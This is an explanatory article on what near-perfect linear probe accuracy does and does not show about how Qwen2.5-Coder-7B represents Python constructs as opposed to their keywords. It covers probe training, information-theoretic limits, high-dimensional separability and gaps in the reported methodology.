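# What near-perfect linear probe accuracy shows about programming concepts in code models

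## Code models, layers and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether those numbers carry a given piece of information about the network's input. The network stays unchanged during this training. Researchers first used probes widely on models of natural language and later on code models, which are language models trained mostly on source code to predict the next piece of text. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) used probes to distinguish 24 Python constructs, including for loops, imports and assertions, from snippets that only mention the same keywords. The probes were 97.6–99.7% accurate at every one of the 28 layers of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. How to interpret this accuracy depends on how the model turns a program into numbers and how the probe is fitted to them.

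### From source text to vectors

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is the seven-billion-parameter model in a family of code models from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a main training corpus of 5.2 trillion tokens (70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics), followed by about 300 billion tokens of longer code sequences. The model was trained to predict the next token or fill a gap in the middle of a file, with no labels for grammar. If its internal numbers distinguish a for loop from other code, the distinction arose as a by-product of predicting text.

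A tokeniser first cuts the source text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list, and the model works on these rather than on characters. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 151,643 regular tokens for the Qwen2.5 models. Byte-level byte-pair encoding builds the list by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Frequent strings therefore tend to become single tokens, while the tokeniser splits a rare variable name into several.

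A code model's tokens differ from those of Python's own lexical analyser, which sorts text into grammatical kinds such as NAME, STRING and INDENT, according to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*. The analyser treats a quoted string as one STRING, whatever words it contains. The model's tokeniser has no such categories and splits the inside of a string like any other text, so the word "break" in quotation marks may well become the same token as the statement `break`.

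Next the model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which in the 7B model is a list of 3,584 numbers. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position, that is, for each place in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward block known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. If x is the stream before a layer, then

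a = x + Attention(x)

x′ = a + MLP(a)

and x′ is what the next layer receives. (Qwen models also rescale the vector before each block, a step the formulas leave out.)

The attention block is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. In this model, each layer's attention block has 28 heads. For a given position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum transformed copies of the vectors. Models in this line use causal masks, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) notes the same masking for the preceding generation.

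The MLP block then works on each position separately. It expands the 3,584 numbers to 18,944, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 3,584. The resulting vector, which the block adds to the stream, is the MLP output that Wilam recorded. In *CSP-Atlas*, an earlier paper on a smaller model, Wilam (2026) uses "neuron" for one coordinate of this output. Many other writers use it for one of the units in the expanded middle of the block, so a layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 3,584 neurons by his definition and 18,944 by theirs.

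It matters whether a probe gets the residual stream or the MLP output. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe on the stream at layer 20 can therefore succeed because of something that layer 3 wrote. The MLP output at layer 20 contains only what that block adds, but the block computes it from the accumulated stream and may write out existing information again in altered form.

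After the last layer the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next.

The causal mask also explains why an experimenter who wants one vector per snippet usually takes the one at the last token. The first position has access only to the first token, so in `msg = "for break results"`, the vector at `msg` cannot reflect the string that follows. Only the last position can receive information from the whole snippet, and Wilam gives this as the reason for reading activations there. (An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one position for a given input.) But the last position may not receive all of that information. Its vector starts as the embedding of the last token, and attention adds what the trained weights select, which should mostly be what helps predict the next token. For example, if the model keeps the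 information about a loop at the position of the colon, the last position may hold only part of it. Wilam lists this as a limitation of his method.

### The concept and its keyword

To say that a snippet "contains a for loop" one needs a definition that does not go by spelling, and Python's parser supplies one. The parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose nodes stand for grammatical constructs. Take a two-line loop:

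```
for x in prices:
    print(x)
```

Its tree, somewhat shortened, is

```
Module(body=[
    For(target=Name('x'),
        iter=Name('prices'),
        body=[Expr(Call(Name('print'), [Name('x')]))])])
```

The `For` node has slots for the loop variable, the iterable and the body. In `x = 42  # for`, the word "for" appears only in a comment, which Python's syntax ignores, so the tree holds a single assignment.

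For these probes, a programming concept is a category of this kind. The grammar in the Python documentation's *ast* page shows that concepts and keywords are only loosely related, even in code where the keyword has a grammatical function.

| Source text | Node in the tree | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| `for x in y: ...` | `For` | keyword and concept together |
| `[x for x in y]` | `ListComp` | keyword "for" at work, no `For` node |
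| `from y import x` | `ImportFrom` | keyword "import" at work, no `Import` node |
| `a if c else b` | `IfExp` | keyword "if" at work, no `If` node |
| `elif y: ...` | `If` | concept present under another keyword |
| `{"break": True}` | `Dict` | the word is only part of a string |

In ordinary code, a keyword and the construct it introduces nearly always appear together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model has learned. If part of a model responds strongly to for loops, it may be responding to the loop itself or only to the word "for". Wilam observes that these two hypotheses make the same predictions on well-formed loops and differ only where the word appears outside its grammatical role.

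The snippets fall into two families. A concept prompt contains the construct in its proper role. A checker prompt contains the keyword without the construct: in a string, in a comment, as a dictionary key, or inside a longer name such as `breakdown_count`. The parser confirms that each checker prompt is valid Python and that its syntax tree lacks the construct's node, so the labels are very reliable. The two families still differ in other ways, because a keyword in a string comes with quotation marks and a keyword in a comment comes with a hash sign.

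### The linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and returns a probability p that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a positive score means "concept" and a negative one means "no concept". This method is called logistic regression. On an MLP output of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe has 3,584 weights and one constant. The same formula is used in research on quite different subjects. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies it to the residual stream to predict whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

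Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The activation (1.2, 0.4) gets the score 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82. The activation (0.2, 0.9) gets 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.27. The probe therefore assigns the first snippet to the concept and the second to the checkers. Points with a score of zero lie on the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, which divides the plane in two. People call w the probe direction because it points at right angles to this line, towards the "concept" side. In 3,584 dimensions, the calculation is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface of 3,583 dimensions.

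Training finds w and b from examples. The procedure below closely follows the Bau Lab's *Tutorial* for students of interpretability.

1. Collect snippets and label each one, y = 1 for a concept prompt and y = 0 for a checker prompt. Equal numbers of both are best, since otherwise a probe can score well by always giving the commoner answer.
2. Run every snippet through the frozen model, whose own weights do not change at any point.
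3. Store the activation at one layer and one token position, for instance the MLP output at the last token of layer 12.
4. Set some snippets aside. On the rest, find the w and b that make the training loss as small as possible.
5. Let the fitted probe label the snippets set aside, and count how many it gets right. That share is the held-out accuracy.
6. Do the same again, with a fresh probe, for each of the other layers.

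The loss in step 4 is the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

For each of the N training snippets, the expression in brackets equals the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong one adds a lot. The last term, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which the experimenter chooses.

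The penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit when a flat surface separates the training examples perfectly, as the small example shows. If the true labels are 1 and 0, the average cross-entropy of the two activations is 0.26. Doubling the weights and bias to w = (4, −2) and b = −1 leaves the dividing line and every snippet's predicted label unchanged, but it moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.12 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.09. Doubling again would lower it further. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is 0.1 for the smaller weights and 0.4 for the doubled ones, so the smaller weights have the lower total, 0.36 against 0.49. In many dimensions, the penalty also affects which of the many possible separating surfaces the fit produces, and therefore the probe direction.

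Step 5 guards against a probe that has memorised its training set. The Bau Lab recommends using 80% of the examples for training, 10% for choices such as the size of λ, and 10% for the final score. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses a two-way split of 90% and 10%. In either case, the held-out accuracy is measured on new snippets from the same source as the training snippets. If one script generated them all, the score is weak evidence about code that a person wrote.

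Step 6 goes back to Alain and Bengio, who compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in several places at once. The property being predicted can also be non-grammatical. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerable code, gives the number of lines in a snippet as an example of what a probe after each layer might predict.

Karmakar and Robbes (2021) were among the first to apply probing to code models, in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* One of their tasks was to identify the AST node type of a piece of Java code. There were 20 types and 10,000 samples, divided equally among the types, so guessing would give 5% accuracy. Linear probes reached between 85.5% and 92.55% on the four models tested. However, BERT, which was trained on English text and not code, reached 89.9%, higher than two of the three models trained on code. Karmakar and Robbes suspect that the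 code models had encoded less about code than one would expect. They also remark that comparing accuracy between models or layers is usually more important than the raw accuracy of a probe. Even an accuracy near 100% needs such a comparison.

People use probes to study two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a concept can be read from the model's activations. The second is whether the model uses the concept, so that its predictions would change if the encoded information changed. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence on the first question, at least for a linear classifier and for snippets like those in the test set. Accuracy alone cannot settle the second, because training the probe never involves the model's output. The Bau Lab gives the hypothetical example of a probe that finds the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, even though the model probably doesn't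 use vowel counts at all. A code model is more likely to use information about for loops, since what may come next in a program depends on its grammar, but testing this requires altering the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change.

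## The experiment: probes for 24 Python concepts at 28 layers

The probe result depends on two 2026 papers by Wilam. *CSP-Atlas*, from May, introduced the concept and checker prompts and applied them to a small Python model. *What, Where, and How*, from July, moved to two larger code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, and added Rust as a second language. Both papers are mainly about finding the neurons that respond to a concept. The probes are a supporting check in the July paper, limited to one short subsection and an appendix figure. That paper describes its prompts in only a few lines, so anyone repeating the experiment has to start from the May design.

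### Concept prompts

The May study used circuit-sparsity, a model OpenAI released in 2025. It has 8 layers, each with an MLP output of 2,048 numbers, and Wilam reports that most of these numbers are exactly zero for any given input. The study covers 43 AST node types and 63 built-in objects, including `print`, `range` and `ValueError`. Each concept prompt combines a node type with a builtin, such as a for loop with `range`.

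A script builds the snippets with two functions from Python's standard library. `ast.parse()` turns source text into a syntax tree, and `ast.unparse()` turns a tree back into text. Going through the tree ensures that a snippet is valid Python and contains the intended node. (It also strips out comments, because the tree does not store them.)

The script then varies three things. Variable names come from five fields: finance, biology, gaming, physics and e-commerce. The construct sits at the top level of the file in about 40% of the prompts, inside a function in about 30%, and inside a class method in the remaining 30%. Some prompts also have unrelated code before or after the construct, which the paper calls padding. Two prompts for a for loop over `range` might look like this:

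```
for price in range(10):
    total = price
```

```
lives = 3
class Player:
    def update(self):
        for level in range(5):
            self.score = level
```

A neuron that is active on both snippets cannot be responding only to the name `price` or to the presence of a class. The more the prompts differ apart from the loop, the more likely it is that what their activations share comes from the loop.

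Finally, the script discards snippets to which the model assigns a very low probability and keeps the top 50 for each pair of node type and builtin. The paper does not give the cut-off.

This yields 63,800 prompts from 1,276 pairs. The paper describes pairing every one of 43 node types with every one of 63 builtins, which would give 2,709 pairs, so the prompts cover a little less than half of the combinations. The paper does not explain which pairs are missing or why. On average, a node type appears with about 30 builtins and has nearly 1,500 concept prompts.

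### Checker prompts

For each concept with a suitable keyword, the script also writes 50 checker prompts, spread over five categories. Wilam illustrates them with the keyword "break":

| Where the keyword appears | Example |
|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` |
| In a comment | `x = 42  # break` |
| In an identifier | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
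| In a printed string | `print("break time")` |

Every checker prompt must parse as valid Python, its syntax tree must lack the concept, and the keyword must appear as a token in the tokeniser's output. The data released with the May paper contain 2,848 checker prompts for 58 concepts and builtins, slightly fewer than the expected 2,900.

The third test depends on the tokeniser. In `breakdown_count`, "break" is a separate token only if the tokeniser splits the name after the fifth letter. The May study ran this test with the small model's tokeniser. Qwen's may split the name elsewhere, and then the snippet would not contain the token the model receives for a real `break` statement. The July paper does not mention whether Wilam reran the test for Qwen or reused the May prompts. It gives the same three kinds of variation and the same number of prompts per pair. It says the keyword was placed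 in strings, comments and variable names, which may be a shorter description of the same five categories.

The five categories do not cover every way a keyword can appear without its concept. In the May paper, Wilam says he left out docstrings (strings that document a function), type annotations and f-strings (strings with expressions inside them). The categories also omit keywords used as syntax in a different construct. The comprehension `[x for x in y]` would pass all three tests as a checker for the for loop, but it belongs to none of the categories, so training never required the probe to distinguish it from a for loop. The probe only had to distinguish for loops from snippets in which "for" is part of a string, a comment or a name.

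### Why 24 concepts qualify

A concept can take part in this comparison only if it has a keyword that can also occur elsewhere. Of the 43 node types, 24 meet this condition. Wilam divides them into two groups:

- Six are complete in a single statement with no nested body: `Import`, `ImportFrom`, `Break`, `Continue`, `Pass` and `Assert`. He calls them modular.
- The other 18 need a body, a target or some other part to be complete. They include `For`, `While`, `If`, `Return`, `Try`, `FunctionDef` and `ClassDef`, along with asynchronous variants.

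The remaining 19 node types have no distinctive keyword. An assignment has an equals sign, a function call has parentheses, and a binary operation has a symbol such as `+`, so there is no word to move into a string or comment to test whether the model responds to the word alone. List comprehensions share the word `for` with `for` loops, so a snippet with `for` in a comment would test loops as much as comprehensions. The May paper therefore groups `ListComp` with the constructs that have no keyword of their own, and no probe result exists for it.

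The July study's 58 Python concepts are the 24 node types and the 34 builtins, out of 63, that also have testable keywords. The probes cover only the node types.

### From neuron sets to probes

The model runs once on each prompt and generates no text. A forward hook, a function attached to part of the network, copies each layer's MLP output at the last token. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this gives 28 vectors of 3,584 numbers for each snippet.

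The main analysis in both papers reduces these numbers to yes or no. It counts a neuron as active if its absolute value exceeds a threshold ε. For a node type such as `For`, it then keeps only the neurons that are active whichever builtin the loop runs over. Call this set A, and call the corresponding set for the checker prompts B. The neurons in A but not in B are the "concept-only" neurons, and their share of A is the concept fraction:

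concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

At layer 5 of the small model, with ε = 0.5, the six modular concepts had 16 such neurons in total. Six of them were also active on the checker prompts, so ten of the 16 (62.5%) were concept-only. This is the highest percentage in the May paper, but it is based on only 16 neurons. The May paper describes such sets and includes no probes or interventions.

Choosing ε is harder in Qwen, where few values are exactly zero. Wilam tried three thresholds. At 0.001 nearly every neuron counted as active, and at 0.1 almost none were specific to a concept. He chose 0.5, where differences between concepts appeared. The May study had also required a neuron to be active in a minimum share of the 50 variations, but in Qwen this filter removed no neurons, because every neuron that passed the threshold was active in all 50.

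A fixed threshold treats a neuron at 0.49 the same as a neuron at zero. The probes in the July paper add logistic regression, which uses the activation values themselves, so many small differences can combine into a clear score.

Wilam trained a separate logistic regression for each of the 24 concepts at each of the 28 layers, 672 probes in all, to distinguish concept prompts from checker prompts. Their accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer. He reports probes only for Python in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, not for Rust or DeepSeek. The ablation experiments, in which he set chosen neurons to zero, are also limited to Python in that model, but the neuron sets cover both languages and both models.

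The paper doesn't state which vectors the probes receive, but they are very probably the same MLP outputs at the last token. The method section describes no other kind of recording and lists the probes among the analyses that follow from it. In the discussion of results, Wilam also describes the probe directions as spread over many neurons below the threshold of 0.5, and he uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the MLP output. This shows that the probes used the original values rather than the yes-or-no version. The length of the weight vectors would not show whether the probes received MLP outputs, because the MLP output and the residual stream both have 3,584 coordinates in this model.

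### Unreported details

Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper would have to make some choices themselves. The table lists eight details that the text omits, with the closest information it gives for each.

| Missing detail | Closest information in the paper |
|---|---|
| Split between training and test snippets | The word "accuracy", with no indication that it is held-out accuracy |
| Regularisation (type and strength of the penalty on large weights) | "Logistic-regression probes" |
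| Class balance | 50 prompts for each pair of concept and context, but no totals for the probes |
| Error bars | The lowest and the highest value |
| Text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the snippet's text and no activations | None |
| Control labels, which are arbitrary labels that show how much a probe can learn without any concept | None for the probes, though the neuron analyses include random comparisons |
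| The same probes on an untrained copy of the model | None |
| Whether the range describes averages over concepts or single concepts | A plot of accuracy by layer |

Some other work on code models does include such a comparison. *INSPECT* (2023), for example, ran 15 probing tasks on eight code models and, like Karmakar and Robbes, included BERT for comparison. BERT was competitive with the code models on some tasks.

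The classes could be equal, for example if a probe for `For` used 50 concept prompts and 50 checkers. They could also be very lopsided if the probe used all the concept prompts from a grid like the one in May. There would then be about 30 for every checker, which would make high accuracy easy to reach.

The appendix on computing resources does not resolve this. It describes two sets of 50 prompts for each concept, which suggests equal classes. But it also gives a total of about 160,000 model runs for each combination of language and model, whereas 58 Python concepts with 100 prompts each would need only 5,800. Multiplying 5,800 by 28 layers gives 162,400, so Wilam may have counted recorded vectors instead of runs. Or he may have used many more concept prompts than the formula implies.

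The class sizes also affect how to read the range. If the classes were 50 and 50, a single probe could not score 99.7% on one pass through the 100 snippets, because one mistake would lower its accuracy to 99%. A score of 99.7% with one mistake requires at least 286 test snippets. With classes of that size, the figures are therefore probably averages, most likely over the 24 concepts at each layer. An average can hide a weak probe. For example, 23 probes at 99% and one at 65% would have a mean of 97.6%. However, Wilam remarks that the probes exceed 97% even for concepts with few concept-only neurons, which suggests that he looked at individual concepts and found no such outlier among these. The paper does not give the 24 accuracies separately.

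The July code is on GitHub in piotrwilam's *Atlas2x2* repository. Its README supplies none of the eight missing details. It describes three parts of the code, which run the model, analyse the saved results and draw the figures. According to the paper, the code for training the probes belongs to the first part, but the README lists only folders for recording activations, applying the threshold and comparing neuron sets there. The README does list a script that plots probe accuracy, and it lists the trained probes' weights among the released data.

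Two of the repository's 39 automated tests check the 97.6–99.7% range by comparing the numbers in the paper with saved results, within a tolerance of 0.005. Passing them confirms that the paper reports those results correctly, but the tests do not retrain the probes, so they cannot show what produced the accuracy.

The probe weights are the most useful item for a replication. A reader could run the public May prompts through Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, apply the weights and calculate the accuracy for each concept. If the July study used different prompts, this would at least test the probes on new snippets from a similar source. The work requires modest computing time. Wilam reports about two hours on a single A100 graphics processor for the probes and ablation experiments together, after 24 hours for recording the activations of both models in both languages.

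### The author's interpretation

Wilam concludes that the distinction between a concept and its keyword is "linearly decodable from the earliest layers, independent of any threshold". For concepts with few concept-only neurons, setting those neurons to zero had no measurable effect on the model's predictions, yet probe accuracy stayed above 97%. He thinks the model represents these concepts in many small values that a threshold of 0.5 excludes. He therefore considers the neuron sets correct but incomplete, and cites their moderate correlation with the probe directions as support. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the probes and ablations together confirm that the neuron sets are functional.

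## Decodability and the effect of many dimensions on accuracy

Wilam's term "linearly decodable" needs an exact definition. A label is decodable from activations if a stated kind of classifier can predict it on new examples from a stated distribution. A full claim of this sort names four things:

- a label Y, here "concept" or "checker";
- a place in the model (layer, component and token position), which supplies an activation h for each snippet;
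- a family V of classifiers;
- a distribution D of snippets.

Y is then decodable with accuracy α if some classifier f in V satisfies

P(f(h) = Y) ≥ α

for a new snippet from D. The claim is only interesting if α is higher than the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer. For Wilam's probes, V is logistic regression, the place is very probably the MLP output at the last token, and D is whatever his prompt script produces. A different choice of any of these can change the answer.

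Whether a feature is decodable can depend on the choice of classifier. The forum post *One axis and two features* describes a small text classifier that stores two independent features along one direction, one in the sign of the projection and the other in its size. Suppose the projections are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A linear probe can decode the sign with a threshold at zero, but it cannot decode the size, because no single threshold separates −3 and 3 from −1 and 1. A classifier that can also use the square of the projection can separate these two pairs, because their squares are 9 and 1.

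### Information and linear access

Python's parser always builds the same tree from the same text, so a snippet's text determines its label. If a layer's activation differs for every snippet, a sufficiently powerful classifier could label every snippet correctly by recovering the text from the activation, parsing it and looking for the `For` node. Without a limit on the classifier family, decodability therefore shows only that the layer retains the information in the text.

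Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument for natural language. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of concept and checker prompts, H(T) is 1 bit. By the data-processing inequality, a computation on a sentence cannot add information about T, so the representations hold at most as much as the sentence. If no two sentences share a representation, one can also compute the sentence from the representations, so the two hold the same amount. For example, BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence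 does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that representations are unique. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers such as Qwen. If the initial weights are random and training consists of finitely many gradient steps, then under mild conditions different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, including Python code from GitHub, in about 5 billion pairs, and no two coincided at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both well above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

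Nikolaou and colleagues' main experiments cover GPT-2, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi models, but not Qwen. Their proof concerns the full hidden state, not the output of a single MLP block. A similar argument may well work for MLP outputs, but they do not give one.

Information can be present in a model's vectors and still be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, their algorithm tries candidates for the next one until the resulting vector matches the recorded one. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 20-token prompts without error in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone is enough in principle, though they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also argues that there is a single correct answer and that the difficulty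 is computing it efficiently.

If the aim is to measure information, Pimentel and colleagues argue, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Their reason is that a probe's cross-entropy on new examples gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits on balanced binary labels, the representation contains at least 0.9 of the label's 1 bit of information. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so raises this lower bound. This goes against the common preference for simple probes, but as an argument about information it seems right, since a linear probe may fail because it is too weak.

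Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that a probe's results depend on more than how much information the vectors hold. They trained multi-layer probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot hold less information than the word alone. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimate of that information was no higher for BERT than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from a limited number of examples. They call for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction" and mention a possible candidate from the same year, but do not offer one themselves.

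That candidate is V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each label y. The definitions are

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first line is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore x. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V is logistic regression, V-information measures how much using the activations can lower a linear classifier's loss.

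Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as its plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing about the plans. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though no processing can create mutual information (the data-processing inequality).

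A simpler example from source code is whether a word is inside a Python string. In the most basic case, it is inside exactly when the number of quotation marks before it is odd. Suppose two slots before the word can each hold a quotation mark. Let a be 1 if the first slot holds one and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second slot.

| a | b | Word inside a string? | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
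| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no (the string has closed) | 1 |

Together, a and b determine the label, so if the four cases are equally likely, their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no line in the plane separates "yes" from "no". Logistic regression can do no better than give every case a probability of 0.5, so the V-information is zero. If a layer of the model computes the product ab as a third coordinate, a linear probe can use the sum a + b − 2ab, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the V-information rises to 1 bit. The layer has made the label linearly decodable without adding any information to what a and b already contained.

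A gain like this would be a real finding about a code model, because it concerns what the layers have computed. Establishing it requires running the same kind of classifier on the input as well, and Wilam reports no such baseline. His accuracies are therefore evidence that a linear classifier can recover the label, but not that the model's computation made this possible.

More recent papers have adopted the framework. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if the encoding is very nonlinear. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which compares the log-probability of the true label with and without the input. On balanced data, a checker prompt that the probe labels correctly with probability 0.98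 has a value of log₂(0.98/0.5), or 0.97 bits. If the probe gives the true label a probability of only 0.2, the value is −1.32 bits, which means the prediction is worse than an even guess made without the activation. Calculating this value for each checker prompt would show where Wilam's probes go wrong, which average accuracy does not show.

### Training accuracy

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 3,585 adjustable parameters, including its constant. Suppose an experimenter fits it to 100 prompts and wants a score of exactly +1 for each concept prompt and −1 for each checker prompt. This gives 100 linear equations with 3,585 unknowns. Unless one prompt's activation vector is a linear combination of the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Even if the experimenter assigned the labels by coin toss, some probe would classify all 100 prompts correctly.

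Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 makes this precise. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on one line. The number of ways to label them that a flat surface can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where the terms in the brackets are binomial coefficients. For three points in the plane the result is 8, which is all of the 2³ labellings. For four points it is 14 out of 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, as in the quotation-mark table, the two failures are the labelling in that table and its reverse. Whenever N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the count is 2^N, so every labelling is separable. In 3,584 dimensions this holds for up to 3,585 points. Even at 7,170 points, half of all labellings are still separable.

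A set of 100 snippets is far below the limit, so training accuracy is uninformative. The same would be true of a set of about 1,533 points, made up of all the concept prompts for one node type in the May data (about 1,484 on average) and 49 checker prompts. Real activations can be so close together that only very large weights separate them, and a penalty on large weights may then leave a few errors. An accuracy slightly under 100% therefore does not show that the probe was tested on new snippets. The value of Wilam's result depends heavily on whether he held some snippets back for testing.

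If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the fitted probe will label only about half of the held-out snippets correctly, because there is no pattern to carry over from the training set. Thousands of extra dimensions make the training set easier to fit, but they don't help the probe predict random labels on new snippets. If a probe labels 98% of a large, balanced set of new snippets correctly, something in the activations correlates with the label. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether that is a surface feature, such as a quotation mark, or a programming construct, such as a for loop.

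As another safeguard, Xu and colleagues give a bound on the gap between the V-information estimated from a sample and its true value. The bound tightens with the square root of the sample size and loosens for richer classifier families. For linear regression with inputs, outputs and weight vectors of length at most one, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 (in units of the natural logarithm) with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 examples by their formula. For a study with 100 snippets per concept, testing the probe on held-out snippets is the more useful check.

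### How weak differences add up

A probe can reach near-perfect held-out accuracy even if no part of the layer responds strongly to the concept. Suppose that each of the 3,584 coordinates follows a normal distribution in both classes, with the same standard deviation, and that the two class averages differ by only 0.07 standard deviations on each coordinate. Suppose also that the coordinates vary independently within each class.

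A single coordinate is then nearly useless, since the best threshold on it gives an accuracy of 51.4%. But a linear classifier can add the coordinates up, with a minus sign for those that are lower in concept prompts. For d coordinates, the difference between the two class averages of the sum is 0.07 × d, while its standard deviation is only √d. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

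Δ = 0.07 × √d

With the threshold halfway between the averages, the accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With all 3,584 coordinates combined, Δ is 4.19, so the accuracy is Φ(2.1), or 98.2%.

| Coordinates in the sum | Separation Δ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 86.6% |
| 3,584 | 4.19 | 98.2% |

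Under the same assumptions, Wilam's range of 97.6–99.7% corresponds to differences of 0.066 to 0.092 standard deviations per coordinate. This fits his suggestion that the model represents some concepts in many small values below his threshold. But a difference of 4.19 standard deviations in a single coordinate, with none in the rest, would also give an accuracy in this range, because the ideal accuracy depends only on the total separation. Systematic differences unrelated to programming concepts, such as the length of the prompts in each set, could also shift many coordinates slightly and add up in the same way.

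Independence is the most doubtful assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, and all the coordinates are slightly higher in concept prompts, the shared noise no longer averages out and the best possible accuracy falls from 98.2% to 63.5%. If instead half the coordinates are higher and half are lower, the classifier can cancel the shared noise by subtracting one half from the other, and the accuracy stays at 98%. The outcome in Qwen depends on the real correlations in its MLP outputs, so the calculation shows only what is possible.

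It also assumes that the classifier has the ideal weights, whereas a real probe has to estimate them. Suppose there are n training snippets in each class, and the weight of each coordinate is the difference between its two averages in the training set. (Logistic regression with a strong penalty gives nearly the same direction.) With n = 40, each estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/40) = 0.22, about three times the true difference of 0.07. Many weights will even have the wrong sign. The expected accuracy on new snippets is then roughly

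Φ(Δ² / (2 × √(Δ² + 2d/n)))

which is 73% for n = 40 and 96% for n = 1,000.

This makes held-out accuracy somewhat stronger evidence when the training set is small. If Wilam trained each probe on about 80 snippets and it labelled 98% of new ones correctly, differences of 0.07 standard deviations per coordinate would not have been enough, at least for a probe this simple. The probe would have needed differences of about 0.13 standard deviations in every coordinate, which is still small for any one neuron, or the same total separation in fewer coordinates.

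### The number of test snippets

With 50 concept prompts and 50 checker prompts, a common split would leave 20 snippets for testing. A probe that gets all 20 right could still have a true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole distribution, well below 100%. If the true accuracy is p and the snippets are independent, the probability of a perfect score is p²⁰. This equals 2.5% for p = 0.832, so the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 100%.

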